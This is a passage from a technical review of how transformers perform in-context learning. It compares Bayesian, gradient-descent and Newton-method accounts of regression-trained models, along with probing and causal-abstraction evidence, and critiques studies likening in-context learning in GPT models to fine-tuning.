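With Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, the posterior mean is ridge regression with penalty σ²/τ². As the noise goes to zero, it becomes the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. Any well-trained model should therefore produce both of the matches that Akyürek and colleagues found. The equation also strengthens the result of Garg and colleagues, who compared errors rather than predictions. Comparing errors is weaker evidence in general, but here a model's error exceeds the minimum by exactly the average squared distance between its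 predictions and the ideal ones. An error of 0.0006 where least squares has none therefore means that the predictions are nearly identical.

The Bayesian account thus competes with the gradient descent account as an explanation of the predictions. It belongs to Marr's computational level, since it derives the function from the training data and the loss without specifying the steps that compute it. The two accounts are compatible if a network calculates the posterior mean by gradient descent. The shallow models are a problem for a simple version of the Bayesian account, because their predictions were not ideal, and Akyürek and colleagues conclude that in-context learning need not minimise the expected error.

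The idea applies well beyond linear regression. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) trains transformers on datasets sampled from a chosen prior and shows that their outputs approximate the exact Bayesian prediction. The method only requires sampling from the prior, so it can be used even when the exact prediction is intractable. *Universal priors* (2026) tests the same idea on distributions chosen because the exact Bayesian estimator performs poorly on them, so a transformer could easily differ from it by doing better. The transformer's predictions stayed very close to the estimator's, including where the estimator was wrong.

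### Inferring a concept from the prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the Bayesian account to text. In their model of pretraining, each document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, which governs how one token follows another. A model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, its prediction is

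p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

If the demonstrations leave only one plausible concept, the model answers according to that concept. It doesn't need training on lists of demonstrations to do this.

Prompts pose a difficulty because they are unlike ordinary documents. A biography might go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, but a prompt that lists people's nationalities jumps from "German" to the next name. These jumps are improbable under every concept, including the right one. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still become optimal as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration raises the odds of the right concept by more than the jumps can lower them. Suppose a typical demonstration is three times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and each jump lowers the odds of the right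 concept by at most a factor of two. Starting from even odds, the odds then grow by a factor of at least 1.5 per demonstration and exceed 50 to 1 after ten. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more evidence per jump.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept occurs in it. It therefore describes how a model could recognise a familiar task, but does not cover learning a new one. Nothing in the proof is specific to transformers. On a small synthetic dataset built to this design, both transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks without attention) learned in context, so an explanation that depends on the algebra of attention can't fully account for in-context learning on this dataset. Xie and colleagues also found that larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same pretraining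 loss, a result that goes beyond their theory.

### Few training tasks or many

For Gaussian regression, gradient descent on the penalised loss converges to the posterior mean, so the two accounts make the same prediction. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, separated ridge regression from the ideal Bayesian predictor by limiting the number of training functions. They drew M weight vectors once, in eight dimensions, and built every training prompt from one of them, with new inputs and noise each time. The ideal predictor for this training data averages the M stored vectors, giving each a weight proportional to

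exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)²).

Ridge regression, by contrast, is ideal when the hidden weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The two predictors differ sharply on new tasks. Suppose training included only the slopes 0 and 2, and a prompt contains many demonstrations with a slope of 1.2. The memorising predictor converges to 2, the nearest training slope, while ridge regression approaches 1.2.

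With up to about 64 training tasks, transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more, their predictions moved towards ridge regression, and they did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000). More training prompts per task made the model more like the memorising predictor below the threshold but more like ridge regression above it, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss. The threshold only about doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, so the training tasks were far from covering the space of possible tasks.

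Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with an estimator that replaces each stored vector with a Gaussian distribution of the best possible width. The transformer still did better on new tasks, so smoothing the stored vectors doesn't explain the result. The paper calls the transformer's behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it differs from the ideal predictions for the actual training distribution. But ridge regression is itself Bayesian, with a Gaussian prior, so whether the label fits depends on which prior is meant.

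Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain when each predictor wins. They treat a trained model's output as a weighted average of the memorising predictor's and that of a generalising predictor, which in linear regression is ridge regression. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the advantage in training loss from memorising, and ΔK is the cost of its greater complexity. They estimate complexity from the compressed size of the code and data that each predictor needs, raised to a power β. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the simpler generalising predictor wins. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it. This accounts for transient generalisation, in which a model first handles new tasks well and then loses the ability as training continues. With more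 tasks, there is more to store and less to gain from storing it, so the reversal takes longer.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ to results from 11 training runs. The formula then accounted for nearly all the variation in the transformers' regression predictions (mean R² of 0.97), including under conditions left out of the fit. They also dispute the threshold reported by Raventós and colleagues, because models in their own experiments kept drifting slowly towards memorising even when the number of tasks was high. If they are right, the threshold may mark the point at which the drift becomes too slow to observe in a normal training run.

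Wurgaft and colleagues say that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. This is reasonable, but it makes the Bayesian account harder to refute, since a departure from the ideal for the training data can be attributed to a preference for simple solutions. The successful forecasts matter more than whether the account is called Bayesian. The formula also isn't fully Bayesian within a prompt, because training fixes the balance between the two predictors. An ideal reasoner would shift towards the generalising predictor if no stored task fit the demonstrations. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to prompts from the training tasks, where this difference matters least.

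### Outside the training range

New functions from the training distribution are a mild test of generalisation. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested more than 30 transformers, with up to 18 layers, on functions of a single number, f(x) = ax + b. Two noiseless demonstrations determine such a function. They trained the models with a, b and x drawn from a standard Gaussian, then tested them with a larger standard deviation for a and b. The table shows the squared errors of their 12-layer model and of two simple methods. Least squares would have no error in any column.

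| Standard deviation of a and b | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer transformer | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Average of the three nearest demonstrations | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always answering zero | 2.19 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199 |

The errors came largely from what Naim and colleagues call "boundary values", limits that the predictions do not exceed. One set of models was trained on functions of the form ax + b, with a, b and x between −5 and 5, so no output in training could be larger than 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. On the function f(x) = 9x, the largest of these models was fairly accurate when the correct answer was between −30 and 30. Beyond that range its answers stayed near the limit, and for still larger values they became erratic. Training on a wider range raised the limits but made the models less accurate on small numbers.

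Naim and colleagues conclude that transformers do not perform linear regression. They propose that the models adapt stored input–output patterns that resemble the prompt, but acknowledge that they haven't shown this to be the mechanism.

Their own example fits the proposal only in part. The model predicted correctly for a slope of 9, well outside the training range, up to the output limit. At x = 3 the correct output is 27, but no training function could exceed 20 there. The exact Bayesian predictor for this training distribution could not exceed 20 there either, because it gives steeper functions no probability. In this case, least squares with a cap on the output describes the model better than the exact Bayesian predictor does.

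The cap could also come simply from normalisation. GPT-2-style transformers normalise the last vector before converting it into a prediction, which limits the size of any output, however accurate the earlier computation. Nothing in training pushes this limit far above the largest output that occurs during training.

### A change of function partway through the prompt

All the experiments so far use one function per prompt. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers on single-function prompts, some with linear functions of two numbers and some with quadratic ones, then tested them on prompts that switched from one type to the other. The more linear demonstrations came before the switch, the larger the error on a later quadratic query. Additional quadratic demonstrations reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before.

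The models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest from this switch, though they had become worse at linear functions. The models trained on a random mixture from the start recovered least.

Least squares would also show this kind of interference, so the interference is not evidence against an ordinary estimator. If a prompt has ten demonstrations of y = x followed by two of y = −x, all with x = 1, the least-squares slope is (10 − 2)/12, or about 0.67. After eight more demonstrations of y = −x, it is still only zero, because an estimator that assumes one function per prompt cannot discard the old data. Rød and colleagues leave a comparison with explicit regression methods to future work, so their results do not establish whether the transformers made the same errors as such an estimator.

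Training on prompts that contain a switch changes the outcome. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used prompts of 30 pairs in which the weight vector changed once, between the 10th and the 20th pair. The ideal method for an unknown change point is Bayesian model averaging. For each possible change point, it makes a ridge prediction from the pairs after that point, then weights the predictions by how probable each change point is given the data. A transformer given only the range of possible change points had almost the same error as this method throughout the prompt. Since no method can do better on average, the transformer's predictions must have been nearly the same too.

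When the input also encoded the exact change point, the transformer matched ridge regression on the pairs after the change. In another version, the new weights were close to the negative of the old ones, so the old pairs were still informative, and the transformer matched a method that uses them to form a prior for the new weights. Dudley and colleagues had proved that a transformer can approximate model averaging, but their construction treats the two weight vectors as unrelated, so it does not account for this result.

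Less is understood about gradual change in the regression weights. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) points out that regression studies of in-context learning typically assume these weights are fixed, and it analyses a gated form of linear attention on prompts where they drift.

### Whether failures refute the match or limit it

An estimator such as least squares is defined for every possible prompt, so an output cap at 30 refutes the claim that a transformer computes least squares on all prompts. Naim and colleagues' conclusion is correct for that broad claim, but it does not follow for the narrower claim that covers only prompts like those used in training. The cap is irrelevant to the narrower claim, and the evidence for it from large models is very strong. Naim and colleagues' own models also satisfied it, with errors near zero on the training distribution.

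If Marr's cash register gave wrong totals only above 65,535, it would be odd to conclude that it doesn't add. Similarly, the output cap limits the range over which a transformer performs regression, and it may tell us more about how the network represents large outputs than about how it fits the demonstrations.

Other failures are less superficial. Comparing Rød and colleagues' models with those of Dudley and colleagues suggests that the errors models make when the function changes depend on what the training prompts contained. This dependence supports the general form of the Bayesian account, in which training determines the assumptions a model applies to a prompt. It also means that "transformers compute least squares" is at best shorthand for a claim about transformers trained on particular data.

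A close match to the ideal predictions within the training distribution shows that training succeeded, but it gives little information about the steps the model takes, because the loss already favours those predictions. Failures outside the training distribution can be more informative about the algorithm. In Garg and colleagues' tests with 40 demonstrations, tripling the hidden weights raised the error from 0.0006 to 0.028, while tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Both changes triple the typical output, so an output cap can't explain why the error was about twenty times as large when the inputs were tripled. Shrinking the inputs to a third also raised the error, to 0.30, while shrinking the weights to a third hardly changed it.

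A direct solution of the least-squares problem would be exact in all four cases. Gradient descent with a fixed step size and a fixed number of steps would show roughly the observed pattern, because larger inputs make it overshoot and smaller inputs make it converge too slowly, while changing the size of the weights has neither effect. Other iterative methods tuned to one input size could fail similarly, as could a network that never learned to handle inputs of unusual size. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from inside the network, such as what its successive layers compute.

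## The intermediate computations of transformers trained on regression

Several groups have looked inside regression-trained transformers to see what the layers compute on the way to a prediction.

### Quantities that a probe can read

Akyürek and colleagues froze a transformer trained on four-dimensional regression and looked in its activations for the vector Xᵀy and the least-squares weight vector. They trained a separate probe for each combination of quantity, layer and number of demonstrations. A probe learns a fixed weight for every position in the prompt, averages the activations with these weights, and passes the result to either a linear map or a small neural network. The probe's error shows how well the layer encodes the quantity, and the position weights show at which positions. If the small network does better than the linear map, the encoding is at least partly nonlinear.

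Xᵀy became readable at about layer 7 and the weight vector at about layer 12, but neither was readable at the input layer. To recover a quantity for the first n demonstrations, the probes mostly read the position of the nth output, the first position with access to all n pairs. With four or more demonstrations, they read the later output positions about equally. This makes sense for the weight vector, because four noiseless demonstrations already determine it.

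The small network did better than the linear map on both quantities, so the model did not store them in the plain form that the hand-built weights use. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) similarly reports that pairs of neurons encode the weight nonlinearly in a tiny transformer given one demonstration with a one-dimensional input.

A flexible probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on problems where every hidden weight was 1, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. When they gave it prompts with random weights, the probes did much worse. This shows that learning to do regression in context made the probed quantities easier to read, but not that the model uses them.

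The two targets also do little to distinguish the candidate algorithms. Gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use Xᵀy, and on noiseless data they all end at or near the least-squares weights. Almost any of them would compute Xᵀy before the weights.

A regression model does not have to compute the weights. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives a simple example. From one demonstration (x₁, y₁) and a query x₂, a model can compute the weight y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂, or compute x₂/x₁ and multiply it by y₁. The second method gives the same answer without computing the weight. Linear attention similarly compares the demonstration inputs with the query before using the demonstration outputs.

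In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) classify a successful probe as evidence of association, not of a causal effect on the output.

*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* includes an experiment that goes somewhat beyond probing. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on prompts whose outputs are linear in a set of features, which a fixed neural network computes from the inputs. Probes read the features best in the lower layers, while the ridge prediction became steadily easier to read towards the top. The researchers then cut one model at layer 4 and fed ordinary regression problems into the upper part through a new one-layer transformer. The upper part solved them almost optimally, although a one-layer transformer trained alone did no better than a trivial predictor. The upper layers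 can evidently do linear regression without the lower ones, but the experiment doesn't show how they do it.

### Progress from layer to layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared how quickly the layers approach the answer with how quickly known algorithms do. Their main alternative to gradient descent was the iterative Newton's method. It keeps an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX and improves it by the rule

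Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ.

The weights at step k are MₖXᵀy. This method is called second-order because it uses the curvature of the loss, which S describes, while gradient descent, a first-order method, uses only the slope.

The earlier example with demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) shows the difference in pace. In that example, S = 5, Xᵀy = 10 and the correct weight is 2. Both methods in the table start with a weight of 1, the result of one gradient step from zero.

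| Stage | Gradient descent weight | Newton's M | Newton weight | Gradient steps needed to match Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.1875 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.1992 | 1.992 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 0.199997 | 1.99997 | 16 |

Here, each gradient step halves the remaining error, whereas each Newton iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains, because 1 − SMₖ₊₁ = (1 − SMₖ)². In any number of dimensions, if M starts as a multiple of the identity, Newton's method passes through exactly the weights that gradient descent reaches after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two methods by how much the predictions improve from one layer to the next, but not by the predictions of a single layer.

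Fu and colleagues adopted Garg and colleagues' set-up, including the 12-layer model. They froze the model and trained a new linear readout on each layer's activations to predict the outputs. For each layer, they then found the number of gradient descent steps and the number of Newton iterations that produced the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers essentially gave the least-squares answer.

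The gap widens on ill-conditioned data, where the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of S to the smallest. To reach an error of ε, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε), while Newton's method needs only about log κ + log log(1/ε). Fu and colleagues gave half of the directions a variance of 100 and the rest a variance of 1, and chose the directions at random for each prompt. The transformer still performed like Newton's method after 21 iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps.

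A retrained readout is a kind of probe, so the model may never form these provisional predictions itself. But a linear readout can only use information already present at the query's position. If its predictions there are as accurate as those from hundreds of gradient steps, the layers below have done far more than one plain gradient step each. This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these models.

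The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. BFGS, another method that builds up information about curvature, also improved about as fast as the transformer, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Each position stores the product of M and its own input instead of the whole matrix M, so the memory grows with d rather than d². However, their construction replaces the softmax with another function, has no causal mask and performs one iteration per layer rather than three.

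Some models may not iterate at all. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that computes the least-squares line directly, using layer normalisation for the division. One trained model of this kind had a low error but apparently did not divide this way. The paper calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear".

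### Gradient methods that converge as fast

Fu and colleagues argue that no fixed preconditioner would suit their ill-conditioned test. A preconditioner can help gradient descent by correcting for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, but in this test those directions change with every prompt. Even on well-conditioned data, preconditioned gradient descent cuts the error by only a roughly constant factor per step, while the transformer's middle layers cut it by a growing factor.

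These answers do not apply to GD++, which uses each prompt's inputs to improve the conditioning between gradient steps. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and converge at a second-order rate.

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, show that training can produce such a method. They trained linear-attention models to fill in the missing block of a matrix, which includes linear regression as a special case. After they removed unnecessary heads and rounded similar weights to common values, each layer's matrices were almost diagonal and could be described by three numbers. The resulting update rule reproduced the activations after every layer, with an average squared error below 0.0006 per entry. Lutz and colleagues identify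 the rule with GD++ and prove that it converges at a second-order rate. They found the same rule when they restricted attention to a few dimensions and when they divided the data among several heads.

A rough calculation suggests that GD++ is also fast enough to explain the pace that Fu and colleagues observed. In the looped model of von Oswald and colleagues, one layer reduced the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 80 to about 16, a factor of five. A Newton iteration at most doubles the share of the answer it has found in the slowest direction, so a fivefold gain takes two to three iterations. The two models have different architectures, so this shows only that about three iterations per layer is a plausible pace for GD++.

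The disagreement is now partly about terminology. Fu and colleagues count the result of Vladymyrov and colleagues as support for their own view because the variant converges like a second-order method. Lutz and colleagues say their rule resembles Newton's method in how it improves the conditioning and gradient descent in how it updates the answer. They also object to calling the whole process gradient descent, since a transformer transforms data and has no explicit parameters of an inner model to update. Either way, deep models trained on regression do not simply take one ordinary gradient step per layer.

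### Softmax attention as a kernel method

Language models use softmax attention and choose among discrete tokens, so classification is closer to what they do than regression is. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studied a single attention layer trained to classify points on a sphere from labelled examples in the prompt.

Their derivation starts with one gradient step from zero weights. At that point the implicit model gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. The error on a demonstration is therefore 1/C for every class, minus 1 for the correct class. The 1/C part shifts the scores of all classes equally, which doesn't affect the final probabilities. After the step, the class scores for a query x are

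(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where yᵢ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Linear attention can compute this sum.

To bring in the softmax, Dragutinović and colleagues replace the dot product with the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/2σ²), which measures how close two points are. This amounts to a gradient step on a much longer list of features. For inputs of length 1, the kernel is proportional to exp(xᵢ · x/σ²), which is also the numerator of a softmax weight. The layer then computes

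c Σᵢ yᵢ exp(xᵢ · x/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · x/σ²).

They treat the denominator as part of a "context-adaptive learning rate", which is smaller when many demonstrations lie near the query.

With five classes, five dimensions and 100 demonstrations, the trained layer closely matched this formula at the best c and σ, both in its predictions and in their sensitivity to the query. A version with the best kernel width but a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the softmax layer, though less confident. Fixing the width at 1 reduced accuracy more, so learning a suitable width explains most of the softmax layer's accuracy advantage over linear attention.

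Most trained layers copied the labels of nearby demonstrations, but some attended to the most distant demonstrations and ruled out their labels. Dragutinović and colleagues call these strategies selection and elimination. The formula above describes selection.

The match is convincing, but calling it gradient descent adds little. Apart from the constant c, the formula is kernel smoothing with weights that sum to one. Its learning rate also depends on the query, whereas gradient descent produces one updated model that is used for every query. As with linear attention, a single step from zero can't show whether the mechanism corrects errors. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) also analyses multi-head softmax attention trained on linear regression in terms of kernels, as a sum of kernel regressors.

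Updates that do respond to errors can also have a softmax form. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) concerns one such method. To see the connection, let zᵢ be an input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, and take the loss Σᵢ exp(−w · zᵢ). Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives

Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−w · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−w · zⱼ),

a softmax average in which the demonstrations that w currently fits worst count most. Over several layers, such a method would make different predictions from kernel smoothing.

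### Editing the estimate

If a model stores an estimate of the weight and uses it, changing the estimate should change the prediction accordingly. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 25 small transformers trained on y = wx, with one to five layers and a single attention head. They first trained a reverse probe, which predicts a layer's activations from w and w². They then replaced the activations with the probe's predictions for w = 0.5, whatever weight the demonstrations implied, and divided the model's output by x to see which weight it had used.

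The edit worked in 4 of the 25 models, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. In models that encoded w mainly through its square, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the model had lost the sign. The four successes are good evidence that those models use a stored weight. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model may keep the same information in more than one place or may never compute w.

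In the same paper, Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring and considered three numerical methods that the models might use. Probes recovered the intermediate quantities of all three, so probing alone could not identify the method. The team then replaced the models' activations with ones reconstructed from each method's quantities. Reconstructions from the matrix exponential method preserved the predictions best, with errors about ten times smaller than for the others. The researchers suspect that the other two sets of quantities were by-products.

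For regression, their edit tests whether a model multiplies a stored weight by the query, not how it computed that weight. A network could therefore pass using gradient descent, Newton's method or simple division.

### The standard set by causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. Researchers match each intermediate variable of the algorithm to a part of the network's activations, then test the match with interchange interventions. They run the algorithm on two inputs, copy a variable's value from one run into the other, and do the same with the matching activations in the network. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change in the same way as the algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these interventions after which the algorithm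 and the network give the same output.

In the running example, three steps of gradient descent on the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) give weights of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and a prediction of 5.25 for the query 3. A second prompt, with demonstrations (1, 6) and (2, 12), gives a weight of 3 after the first step. If that 3 replaces the 1 in the first run, the two remaining steps should move the weight back towards 2, through 2.5 to 2.25, and the prediction should be 6.75. A network that carried the 3 forward unchanged would predict 9. Under Newton's method, swapping M should change nothing, because M depends only on the inputs, which are the same in both prompts.

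The main difficulty is finding the right part of the activations to swap. In von Oswald and colleagues' design, no position stores the weight, so the equivalent edit would have to adjust the targets of all the demonstrations consistently. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) automates the search by using gradient descent to find suitable directions in the activations.

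Interpreting a successful swap would still require assuming that the search found a genuine correspondence and not a statistical artefact, as Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They cite a case in which changing the supposedly correct direction altered a model's behaviour as expected, but changing a perpendicular direction had the same effect.

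None of these studies shows, by the standard of causal abstraction, that a multi-layer softmax transformer performs gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues read quantities without changing them, Fu and colleagues compared rates of progress, and Kantamneni and colleagues edited a weight without testing the steps that correct it. The case is much stronger for linear attention. Lutz and colleagues recovered the update rule from the trained weights, and if a layer's matrices are close to those of the rule, an edit to the layer's input should have nearly the effect the rule predicts.

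## In-context learning compared with fine-tuning in language models

The internal workings of language models are much harder to analyze than those of transformers trained on regression tasks, so researchers have mostly tested the gradient descent hypothesis on language models by comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning. They put demonstrations in a model's prompt, fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations, and measure how similar the results are.

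Comparisons of in-context learning with fine-tuning test the claim that demonstrations change a model's behaviour in the way that fine-tuning its own weights would. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) call this the "strong" correspondence in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. Von Oswald and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues investigated the weaker claim that the forward pass fits a small implicit model. This weaker claim could be true even if the strong one is false.

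### Demonstrations and fine-tuning in two GPT models

Dai and colleagues derived the strong claim from the dual form of attention and tested it on two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They used six classification datasets. SST-2, SST-5 and MR contain film reviews to label by sentiment, Subj contains subjective and objective sentences, AGNews contains news articles on four topics, and CB contains pairs of statements, where the model must judge whether one follows from the other.

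Each prompt had up to 32 demonstrations. Fine-tuning used the same demonstrations in the same order, took one gradient step on each, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. Dai and colleagues list several properties that the two methods share, such as using the same information in the same order and acting only through keys and values. The researchers restricted fine-tuning so that it would have these properties, so the similarities are not findings.

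In-context learning was considerably more accurate than fine-tuning. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model scored 55% with no demonstrations, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with demonstrations in the prompt. The larger model scored 54%, 67% and 76%. The researchers tried at least 36 learning rates on each dataset and kept the best, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

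They then compared the methods on four measures. Two are cosines, which are 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the examples that fine-tuning corrected, the share that demonstrations also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine between the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for a random change |
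| Cosine between attention scores on the query's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to demonstration tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

The results don't fully support Dai and colleagues' conclusion that in-context learning behaves like fine-tuning at the level of predictions, representations and attention. The share in the first row is high partly because in-context learning was accurate overall. On SST-2, the smaller model with in-context learning corrected 91.8% of the examples that fine-tuning had corrected, but it was right on 92.7% of all examples.

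The random baselines are also too easy to beat. Demonstrations and fine-tuning both improve the model on the same task, while a random change does not. Any two changes that make "Positive" a more likely label for a favourable review probably have something in common, whatever caused them. A better baseline would be a different way of improving the model, such as a written instruction. If learning from demonstrations were the same as fine-tuning, the cosines would be close to 1, but none of the averages reaches 0.5.

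Dai and colleagues offered further evidence from an experiment based on momentum, which often improves gradient descent by carrying part of the earlier gradients into each step. By analogy, they added a fading sum of earlier values to the output of attention and trained two models with 350 million weights, one with this change and one without. The change raised average in-context accuracy on six datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, as they note, it also strengthens attention's preference for recent tokens, which is known to help language models, so the improvement doesn't depend on whether values act as gradients.

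### Scores from noise and from untrained models

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length 1 before calculating the changes, which makes unrelated changes look similar.

To see why, let z be the attention output without demonstrations. Suppose that demonstrations change it to z + r and fine-tuning changes it to z + r′, where r and r′ are unrelated noise. In high dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so treat z, r and r′ as perpendicular to one another. The cosine between the actual changes, r and r′, is then 0. Now suppose that the squared length of each noise vector is three times that of z. By Pythagoras, z + r and z + r′ both have length 2‖z‖. After scaling, the change due to demonstrations is

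(z + r) / (2‖z‖) − z / ‖z‖ = (r − z) / (2‖z‖)

and the change due to fine-tuning is the same with r′ in place of r. Both now contain −z, because scaling shrinks the original output in both cases. Their cosine is

(r − z) · (r′ − z) / (‖r − z‖ ‖r′ − z‖) = ‖z‖² / (2‖z‖ × 2‖z‖) = 1/4.

If the noise makes the output c times as long, the same steps give a score of (1 − 1/c)/2, which is 0.15 when the noise is as long as z and approaches 0.5 as the noise grows. Unrelated changes between 1.2 and 1.5 times as long as z would be enough to produce the scores of 0.186 and 0.225 in the table. The random baseline did not reveal the problem because a change drawn directly at random does not contain −z.

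This calculation shows only that noise could produce such scores. Deutch and colleagues tested how much the scaling mattered in practice. The average similarity was 0.187 with scaling, almost exactly the original result, and 0.102 without it.

They also corrected the comparison of attention scores. The original measure compared the scores themselves, which were already fairly similar before fine-tuning. Comparing the changes in the scores gave an average cosine similarity of 0.267.

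Their most important addition was a baseline of untrained models. A transformer with random weights doesn't learn in context, so if its response to demonstrations resembles the effect of fine-tuning, a learned algorithm can't explain the resemblance. The table averages their results over five datasets and omits AGNews, for which they give no untrained scores.

| Model | Changes in attention outputs | Changes in attention scores |
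|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, except for trained embeddings and layer normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Entirely random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference to the similarity of attention outputs, so this part of the original evidence does not support the strong claim. For attention scores, the trained model has the highest average, contrary to Deutch and colleagues' general statement that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones. The trained model's similarity was also highest on AGNews, the dataset without a baseline. Training may therefore produce some similarity, though it is small.

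### Information from later layers

The strong claim has a more basic problem, which Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. Each layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have produced, whereas the gradient for a layer's weights in fine-tuning comes from the loss at the output and passes back through all the later layers.

During in-context learning, the fifth layer of a 24-layer model can't apply to itself the update that fine-tuning would make. That update depends on the layer's gradient on the demonstrations, which depends on what layers 6 to 24 do with its output. When the model processes the query, attention in layer 5 can read only layer 4's output at the demonstrations' positions, not the output of layers 6 to 24.

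A transformer could get round layer causality by simulating a smaller network. Deutch and colleagues cite a construction in which one transformer's forward pass includes a smaller one's backward pass, but they know of no sign that real models do this. A model that did would be training something smaller than itself, which is closer to the weaker claim. Layer causality isn't a problem for von Oswald and colleagues' construction either, because the gradient of a linear implicit model can be computed without information from later layers.

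Deutch and colleagues then tested a form of fine-tuning that respects layer causality. The method predicts the next token from each layer's attention output by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix. This is reasonable because intermediate layers often already give a rough prediction. The method then updates each layer with a gradient step on the error of that layer's prediction, and no gradient passes between layers.

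With this variant, the average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. Both measures improved on every dataset except AGNews. The similarity is still low, since a cosine of 0.167 means the two changes are about 80 degrees apart. The changes in attention outputs were also less similar than in the untrained model with trained embeddings on MR (0.21 against 0.24) and Subj (0.18 against 0.20).

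Layer causality may not have caused the improvement. The variant produces much larger gradients, which may have affected the scores, and Deutch and colleagues did not tune its learning rate separately. They also report untrained scores only for ordinary gradient descent, so the variant has no baseline of its own. The variant would also be hard for a single attention layer to carry out, because it requires the derivative of the softmax. Deutch and colleagues call the results mixed.

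### The order of the demonstrations

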